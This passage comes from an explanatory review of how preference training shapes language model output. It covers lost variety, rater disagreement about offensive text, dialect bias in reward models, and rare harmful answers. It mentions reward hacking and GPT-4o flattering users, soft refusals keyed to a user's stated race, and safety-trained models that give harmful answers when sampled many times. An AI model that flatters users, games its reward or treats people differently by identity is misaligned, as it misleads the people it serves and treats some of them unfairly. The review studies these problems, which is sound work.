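If 80% of raters prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the policy favors that answer by odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, so it writes the other answer about once in a million attempts. It would match the raters' split only if β were 1. Training also exaggerates slight preferences between near-synonyms. If 52% of raters happen to prefer one word, the policy uses it 69% of the time with β at 0.1 and over 99.9% of the time with β at 0.01.

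Slocum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the KL penalty, although an earlier argument for the penalty was that it protects variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising the average reward, which the KL penalty works against. The two accounts are compatible. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always write the highest-scoring answer. The penalty prevents this, but at its usual weight it is too weak to preserve much variety.

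Raters may add to the problem by preferring familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which people tended to favour answers to which an untrained model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. If this preference adds 0.05 × ln(starting probability) to an answer's score and β is 0.1, an answer that was 10 times as probable as another before training becomes about 32 times as probable. More data would not help, because the reward model would be learning a real preference. AI judges may share this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that a judge's apparent preference for its own writing is a preference for text it can predict easily, whoever wrote it.

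The resulting sameness is easy to see in fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models from different developers, which were asked to write a story with no further instructions. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

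Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose data is public. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples for imitation, 8.0% among preferred answers in the preference data, and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that later training amplifies a small pattern. But the study counted only the preferred answer in each pair, so it cannot show that raters favoured lighthouses over the content of the other answers. Many of the training stories also answered specific requests, often for fan fiction, so they might not be a fair comparison for stories written without instructions.

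Later training can flatten a story's rhythm and emotion as well as its vocabulary. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares published stories with continuations written from their openings by four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Human writers alternate between dwelling on a subject and jumping to a new one. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the continuations were 8% less uneven in this way than the originals before any later training. The gap grew to 15% after imitation training and 22% after preference training, then stayed there after training on verifiable rewards. By the end, the style of the continuations hardly depended on whether the opening came from *The New Yorker* or from an amateur website.

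An editor might call this an improvement, since the untrained model was melodramatic. Li and colleagues reply that training overshot and left the model's emotions further from the human level than before. But in their own figures, training brought the model closer in absolute terms. About 20% of the sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the untrained model and 7.5% for the fully trained one. They also reply, more convincingly, that the writing moved away from the style of *The New Yorker*, which has always had professional editors. They did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

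Preference training is only partly responsible for the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, for different versions of a smaller OLMo 3 model. The table shows the change in variety as a percentage of the starting model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
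|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained to imitate the reasoning of two AI models and lost most of its variety before preference training began. The Instruct version imitated a broader mixture, so it had more variety left to lose during preference training. Changing only the reward would therefore leave much of the cause of this narrowing in place. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that narrowing is not inevitable, since some models give more varied answers than the text they are meant to match.

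Less variety can also come with better writing. On story prompts, both fully trained versions lost 63% of their variety, yet an LLM judge preferred their stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all their variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Someone who wants one story is better off with a fully trained model, but the lost variety hurts people who read many of its stories or want one that differs from other people's.

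A model's writing can get worse even when the reward for writing is not at fault. In January 2026, a questioner told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he replied, "I think we just screwed that up," and explained that the company had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. His remark is evidence of neglect rather than reward hacking, though he did not say which part of the training had caused the problem.

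### Limiting how far training goes

A heavier KL penalty weakens any bias, as the first table shows, but also weakens the reward for real quality. The penalty also does little to stop a single verbal habit. Increasing the stock phrase's frequency from 1% to 17% of notes adds only about 0.33 to the KL divergence, while choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds about 5.9. A limit loose enough to allow general improvement will therefore allow many small verbal habits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

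Early stopping takes little effort, but the developer has to know when quality has peaked. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a model that defined true quality. A developer of a writing assistant would need fresh judgements from readers throughout training, and those judgements would have to cover whatever fault training was making worse. The goblins never showed up as a lower score in any evaluation, and GPT-4o's flattery pleased the people who tested the model. Aouad and colleagues' rule could help a developer decide how much further to train after collecting more data, but it does not locate the peak for a particular model.

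An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite research finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Averaging works best on errors that differ between models. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.13. But if all five learned from raters who prefer responses that agree with them, and each model scores such responses 0.3 too high, the average is also 0.3 too high. Training the models on judgements from different kinds of people might help more than adding more models trained on the same judgements.

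### Rewarding variety

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part keeps the policy's answers likely under the starting model, and the other, weighted by α, rewards variety. If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, α replaces β in the formula for the odds. The answer that 80% of raters prefer then appears 94% of the time when α is 0.5, and 80% of the time when α is 1.

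They tested the method by asking a 7-billion-parameter model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. After ordinary preference training, the model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Choosing each word more randomly made the stories more varied but produced scraps of computer code and made-up words. The new method added about as much variety with much less damage. It worked best at settings between ordinary training and an exact match with the raters' split, perhaps because some minority votes are mistakes that a model should not reproduce.

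Other methods change the reward itself. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a common approach that multiplies a quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs from others to the same prompt. A good but ordinary story that scores 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for difference would get a reward of 0.09, while a fairly good and unusual one that scores 0.6 for both would get 0.36. Nonsense would get almost no reward if the quality scorer could distinguish it from originality, but existing scorers do this poorly. The paper's own alternative leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to supply extra text for the prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. To use this for stories, a developer would have to decide when two stories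 count as the same outcome.

When a model doesn't know what a reader wants, varying its answers at random can suit fewer readers than always giving the most popular one. If 70% of mourners would like a condolence note with a joke and 30% a formal one, a policy that always sends the joke suits 70% of them, while one that chooses at random in the same proportions suits only 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Random variety is more useful when many answers would suit the same reader, as with names for a character, or when the user can see several drafts and choose.

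### Counting words

Comparing word frequencies can catch tics that reward-model benchmarks miss. Hamilton and Mimno generate many answers to simple requests, then compare how often each word appears in them and in human writing. This requires no access to the model's training, and their 20,000 stories cost $180. OpenAI's method requires access to the rewards but gets closer to the cause, because it compares the scores of answers to the same task with and without a suspicious word. Running that comparison on every reward before training would be better than waiting for users to complain.

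Filtering individual words out of the training data is a weaker remedy. If a reward favours whimsical animals in general, removing examples that mention goblins could leave those that mention raccoons and pigeons. Someone also has to read the examples, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Word counts can also overstate variety. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, one trained model's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases than the starting model's but were more alike in meaning. An audit would therefore also need measures of plot, theme and emotion, like those in *Narrative Flattening*. Flattery needs a separate test, because a model can tell a user that a bad decision is brave without using any unusual words.

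## Who decides that a text is offensive

Counting words detects offence even less reliably than it detects verbal tics, because the same slur can be an attack from a stranger or a greeting between friends. A developer who wants to penalise offensive answers needs people to judge them, and those judgements depend on who the judges are and how much of the conversation they see.

### Members and non-members of the targeted group

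Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, compared how people rate posts about their own group with how outsiders rate the same posts. They started with 2,520 machine-written posts about women or about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican or Muslim people. They also placed many of these in invented conversations, which brought the total to 6,822 items. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each item from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The 828 raters, all in the United States, gave about 40,000 ratings.

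Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" for posts that members find toxic but non-members judge acceptable, and "amplified harm" for posts that members find benign but non-members object to. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. A detector trained on non-members' labels would therefore let through some toxic posts about Asian people and block harmless posts about Black people.

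Some of the 27.5% is probably due to chance. If each member of a group gives the group's usual verdict 80% of the time, two panels of three members, each deciding by majority, would still disagree on about 19% of posts. But chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm equally often, so the imbalance between them is better evidence than the 27.5% that membership matters. The raters were also judging whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so non-members had to guess how other people would react. Some of their errors may come from ignorance rather than different values.

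Suvarna and colleagues then tested existing detectors, counting the members' verdicts as correct. Three moderation tools averaged 63.6% accuracy, and the best general language model reached 69.7%. About 40% of the posts are toxic, so labeling every post non-toxic would be right about 60% of the time. On posts with a conversation attached, the existing tools averaged 59.6%, no better than labeling every post non-toxic.

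Training on this kind of post improved accuracy much more than the choice of raters did. An 8-billion-parameter model was 64.3% accurate before this training. Its accuracy rose to 75.2% with members' labels, 74.9% with the majority vote of members and non-members, and 72.3% with non-members' labels alone. The test had 669 posts, so the gap between 75.2% and 74.9% is about two posts. The case for asking members therefore depends more on whose judgment should count than on a large gain in accuracy.

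*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that raters' ethnicity and gender consistently explain part of the polarisation in toxicity ratings. But Xu and Jurgens warn against predicting a person's labels from their group's average, since people within a group differ too.

### The same post in a different conversation

One post in ModelCitizens, about Asian people, proposes to "keep them from coming here in the first place". The same words would be harmless in a discussion of garden slugs. To study the effect of context, Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write comments before and after each post, creating one harmful conversation and one benign one. They removed the conversations that human checkers found unconvincing.

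Adding a conversation changed labels mostly from benign to toxic for posts about women, Muslim people and Black people, and mostly from toxic to benign for posts about the other five groups. It also brought members' and non-members' labels closer together on posts about Asian and Black people, but moved them further apart on the rest, mainly because non-members missed more harm.

A language model wrote these conversations, so the results don't show how often context changes a verdict on a real website. They do suggest that a developer can't fix a detector that ignores context just by making it stricter or more lenient. A stricter detector would catch more of the hidden insults but also block more of the harmless posts.

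The conversation may also leave out who is speaking. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity. They asked 21 people from the targeted groups whether they would report posts as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, were closer to the answers for authors outside the group, so a group member using a reclaimed slur among friends would tend to be scored like an outsider.

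### What a majority vote discards

When several raters label a text, developers usually keep only the majority's label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what this discards from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the dataset includes each worker's label.

The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, all three raters objected to 42.6% of the disputed posts but disagreed about whether they were "hateful" or "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise this distinction, but for the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one rater chose "normal", so the raters disagreed about whether the post was objectionable at all.

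The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some evidence about whether they had misread the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both raters in a pair had highlighted by the number that at least one of them had. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", this overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Most of these raters seem to have noticed the same things and judged them differently, although a careless rater would probably highlight an obvious slur too.

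Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small, fairly old language model, on the majority's labels and on two alternatives that keep more of the disagreement. The last column shows each version's average confidence when it got a dispute between "hateful" and "offensive" wrong.

| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
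| Share of raters who chose each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate predictions for 106 raters, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

An accuracy of 58% on disputed posts may be close to the best possible result, though Muhumuza and colleagues treat it as a failure that neither alternative fixed. The test counted the majority of three raters as correct, so disagreement among raters limits a model's accuracy, as it does in the writing benchmarks. If 60% of all possible raters would call a post hateful, even a model that always gave the more common answer would match the majority in only 60% of two-to-one votes.

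The differences in confidence matter more for training a policy, because if developers use a detector's output as a penalty, a confident mistake changes the policy more than an uncertain one. Training on the share of raters who chose each label lowered this confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging separate predictions lowered it further, but accuracy on disputed posts that most raters labeled offensive fell from 45.4% to 24.5%.

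### Three reasons why raters disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement between raters, which are mistakes in the task, ambiguous policy and differing values. A split vote does not show which cause is responsible. Clearer instructions and quality checks can reduce mistakes, and better wording can make a policy less ambiguous. These remedies will not make raters with different values agree, so developers have to decide how to take account of their views.

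Asking raters for their reasons takes time, and the answers can be unreliable. Oesterling and colleagues instead use Annotator Policy Models, which infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. They first compile a list of concepts that might affect safety, such as "ammunition", and use a language model to mark which ones each text contains. For each rater, they then fit a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels. A rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". A text counts as safe unless it triggers a rule. Since every rater's rules use the same concepts, a program can list the rules that one rater follows and another does not.

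The method was tested on one AI rater instructed to treat weapons as safe and another instructed to treat drugs as safe. The rules it inferred correctly showed the difference. With five ordinary AI raters and two datasets, the rules predicted 71–83% of verdicts but identified only 47–78% of the texts that a rater had called unsafe. The inferred rules therefore only partly describe how a rater judges.

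Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation has safety ratings from 123 people and a reference label from experts. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last response, but some mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Oesterling and colleagues classify this disagreement as ambiguity.

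Raters from different demographic groups also disagreed. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe. These conversations illustrate differences in values but don't establish how common such differences are.

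The method shows what raters disagree about but doesn't explain why. A rater who marks the whole conversation may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a polite reply to abuse is itself harmful. Developers could find out by clarifying the instructions and asking again. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate even then, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers toxicity in comment threads, adds that some disagreements are not real disputes, since two different answers can both be correct and one disagreement can follow automatically from an earlier one.

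Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the system flags anything that any group considers harmful. This would reduce missed harm. But the added rules can only make the system flag more text, so they would not reduce amplified harm, the more common problem in ModelCitizens, or help a group that wants outsiders to stop flagging its own speech.

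### How the bias reaches reward models

Reward models learn from human judgements, so they can also learn the raters' biases, including biases about dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rule-based programs to translate 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, along with their prompts, into the dialect. They assumed that the better answer in each pair remained better after translation.

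The models' average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, so they made nearly a fifth more mistakes. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When one prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone, a reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher in the translated version.

All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the mainstream versions, even when the prompt was in African American Language. This alone need not be a fault, because speakers of a dialect may not want a chatbot to use it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American Language speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because the models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

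The programs that translated the text may have caused part of the effect. Dialect speakers rated the naturalness of one program's output at only 3 out of 5, and a reward model might penalise any odd-looking text. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two favoured neither. However, these texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike what a reward model usually scores.

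A later paper, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found no uniform bias. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in the African American dialect than to words found only in standard English, but they often penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. Adding a fixed bonus for dialect would therefore correct some scores and distort others.

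A reward model's scores can also depend on the identity of a person in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. An equal bonus for every answer to a prompt would cancel out in GRPO. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the version of the prompt it was shown, so training would teach the policy to tailor its answers to race or gender.

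### Scoring one word at a time

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and another to "freedom". Some models gave words for social groups, such as "homosexuals", some of their lowest scores, alongside violent words or fragments of computer code.

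They then compared the models' rankings with those of visitors to a website, who choose which of two things they rank higher. Among about 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the visitors but 6,591st on average for the models. This gap is very large, although the website's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not.

Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. A low score need not mean that the model has learned hostility towards the group. In a related search for short answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". A policy trained on such a reward might avoid mentioning these groups even in harmless or useful answers.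 Christian and colleagues did not train a policy to check this, and a word's score on its own may differ from its effect on the score of a sentence.

### Values from before the ratings

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from Meta's Llama models with others built from Google's Gemma models, using lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success", and about relationships, such as "friends". On prompts such as one about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower. The original language models differed in the same way.

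To rule out differences in the ratings as the cause, the researchers trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Closing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs. But reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others after that much training. Two public reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

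A preference for "freedom" over "love" is not offensive, and the study did not test whether attitudes to social groups carry over in the same way. The study does show that recruiting the right raters gives a developer only partial control over the reward. Instructions may not give full control either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes, and that prompting the models to adopt a group's preferences did not solve the problem.

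### Whose judgement should count

One position is that the majority should decide, because a system that serves everyone needs standards that most people accept. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a set of safety classifiers for Polish, argues that because judgements of safety are subjective, community consensus is a better target than experts' labels alone. Volunteers supplied more than 25,000 labels in the first week, and the developers still collect labels to update the system as norms change.

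The strongest objection to majority voting is that it can routinely outvote the people a text is about. If one rater in ten belongs to the targeted group, a random panel of three has no members of the group 73% of the time, and members form a majority less than 3% of the time. Adding raters to the panel makes a majority of members even less likely. Outsiders can then approve texts that insult the group and block its harmless speech.

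Others would give the decision to the targeted group, which bears the harm and knows how its members use the words. Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating group members' labels as the standard. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that any single label can hide a choice about whose values define harm, and recommends involving the people most exposed to harm.

But members of a group often disagree with one another. When Chance and her colleagues asked people about slurs against their own groups, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.15 for a homophobic slur, 0.06 for a racist one and 0.21 for a sexist one. The raters were few, had no training and saw posts with little context, all of which could have lowered agreement. Alpha was higher in ModelCitizens, from 0.30 to 0.47, but a developer who defers to the group must still choose which members to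 ask. Some posts also concern more than one group. One post in ModelCitizens calls the hijab a symbol of oppression and tells women not to wear it. The dataset labels Muslims as the target, but a panel of women might judge the post differently.

Using raters from the targeted group also means paying people to read abuse about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues favour recruiting such raters, but only with informed consent, fair pay and mental-health support.

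A written policy removes the need to vote on every text. Raters can apply it even when they disagree with it, and outsiders can read it and object. The main difficulty is that someone has to write and interpret it. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves open whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it. Any answer favours some people's values over others', so a policy's wording can obscure the choice of whose judgement counts.

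This objection is weaker if whoever writes the policy publishes their choices and tests them with the people affected. Ratings from the targeted group could show where the policy misses harm and where it blocks harmless speech, even if members of the group disagree about some posts. Raters would also need to know who is speaking and to whom, because they can't tell from the wording alone whether a slur comes from a friend or a stranger.

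## What feedback can and cannot remove from a model's output

Even if a developer has decided whose judgement counts and the raters know who is speaking to whom, training on their ratings will still leave some harmful output. Raters can penalise only what they notice, and their feedback mostly corrects answers that the model happens to write during training. Whether an answer does harm can also depend on what its reader does with it, which raters can't see.

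### Prejudice that raters do not notice

Raters can mark down an answer that insults Black people, but prejudice is much harder to spot in an answer that never mentions race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measures this less visible prejudice by adapting a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker.

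In their version, called matched guise probing, a language model reads a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and the researchers record how probable it makes various adjectives as the next word. They do this once with a tweet in African American English and once with a version in standard American English. An adjective's score is

average over all tweets of ln(probability after the African American English version / probability after the standard version)

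Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning, and a second set of tweets with different meanings. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after one version of a tweet and 0.2% after the other, that pair contributes a log ratio of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The results show covert stereotypes because the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt stereotypes, the researchers named the group in the prompt.

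They then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, and GPT-3.5, which it trained with feedback. People had rated how favourable each adjective was, from −2 to 2. The table shows the average rating of the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group (overt) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
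| Only the dialect (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate" when the prompt named the group, but "lazy" and "aggressive" when it only used the dialect. The overt improvement was statistically significant and the covert one was not. The sample was too small to rule out a covert improvement of about half a point, but that would still be less than half the overt improvement.

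These associations also affected the models' decisions about people. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers and raters remove overt racism because they know to look for it, while few people know about the covert kind. The format of preference data probably adds to the problem, because a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, but this prejudice is a difference between the answers that two people receive. If a model suggests that someone work as a cook, a rater has no reason to object without seeing what it would have suggested if the same person had written in standard English.

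GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than feedback, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training Llama 3 8B with three preference-training methods. Overt associations shifted, but the covert pattern stayed much the same with every method. It also changed little when they trained for longer, used other preference datasets, started from a different model or translated the training data into African American English. The researchers had the resources to adjust only a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that none of their harmlessness data was designed to correct covert bias. Their result shows that ordinary feedback leaves this bias in place, but it doesn't show whether feedback designed to correct it would also fail.

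Teaching a model to avoid the subject of race may make covert bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after this kind of training. Agreement with explicit stereotypes fell to almost 0%, but biased responses on tests of implicit association became more common. The trained models often did not represent race internally, and when the researchers restored that information, bias fell by 54.9%.

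### What newer models do

Covert dialect bias persists in more recent models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini by having them rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably on nearly every trait, with the largest gaps in ratings of how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets were. The gaps grew when the models rated both versions side by side, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

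Naming the dialect in the prompt did not remove the bias, and in side-by-side ratings it widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Both this result and the 2024 finding that overt stereotypes had improved could be true, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. A model could have learned to praise African Americans and still be biased against their dialect.

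Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When Llama rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap between the two versions' scores for half of the traits and widened it for others. Side-by-side ratings did not improve consistently.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, April 2026), a follow-up, examined how models answer people instead of how they describe them. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests included a profile stating that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others had no profile, and the instruction was in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

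Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The other 97.8% were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 soft refusals to users who stated that they were Black, compared with 116 when the instruction was in African American English.

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect reduces refusals. However, the instruction in standard English with no profile produced only 95 soft refusals, so the stated identity seems to have mattered much more than the dialect. Many of the soft refusals may also reflect confusion about an unfinished sentence rather than caution about a sensitive topic.

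Answers to requests in dialect were slightly less sanitised than answers to requests in standard English. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic measure of negative attitudes was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singaporean English. The study supports the view that models respond differently to a stated identity than to a dialect. But the researchers did not compare models before and after feedback training, and they wrote the dialect instructions themselves, with help from language models.

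### Answers too rare to correct

During training, raters never see some of the answers they would readily penalise. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the policy writes it. Otherwise, the probability can fall only indirectly, when other answers become more likely or when the model generalises from similar bad answers.

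Suppose that a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a certain harmful answer each time it responds. The chance that 500,000 training samples never include it is

(1 − 0.000001)^500,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

If the released model then answers a billion similar requests a day, it will write the harmful answer about a thousand times a day. Testing before release is unlikely to reveal the problem, because evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A test with 1,000 requests would have a 0.1% chance of producing this answer.

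Training also slows down as bad answers become rarer. In the simplest case, with one good answer and one bad one, each step lowers the log odds of the bad answer by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability. Halving a probability of 0.01% therefore takes about 100 times as many steps as halving a probability of 1%.

If a harmful answer's reward is 1 point lower than that of the alternatives and β is 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy divides the answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, however rare the answer was to begin with. In practice, the answer has to come up during training before it can be penalized. Even the ideal policy would give it some probability, because no finite penalty reduces the odds to zero.

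Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the slowdown with a very small language model that continued one prompt with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning quickly made swearing less likely, then almost stopped improving. Their method trains a second model to find low-scoring answers that the first model might still write, and lowers the probability of those answers directly. With this method, swearing kept getting rarer and the average reward barely changed, but each training step needed about twice as many samples.

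### Targeted prompts and generalisation

Developers can write prompts that make a rare answer more likely to appear. If the answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each response to those prompts, 500 samples have a 99% chance of including it at least once, and training can then act on it.

Training on one kind of prompt can also change a model's answers to other kinds. ChatGPT's goblins spread this way, and good behaviour can too. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that training models to reason about written principles reduced serious violations of principles that were not in the training data, including in unfamiliar domains. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports that the effects of safety training largely persisted after further training to make tool-using models more helpful.

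But training does not always generalise. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), for example, finds that refusals learned in text sometimes do not carry over when a model controls a robot. Safety training can also leave a small chance of a harmful answer to requests it was meant to cover. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five fairly small safety-trained models. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

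| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 attempts per request it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. But if the judge's error rate was the same for every model, errors could explain at most the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, so most of the harmful answers from the two Llama models were probably real.

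To estimate these small probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the modified copy

If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.0005, the original model's chance of a harmful answer is about 0.2 × 0.0005, or one in 10,000. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that an innocuous rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can be far off for another.

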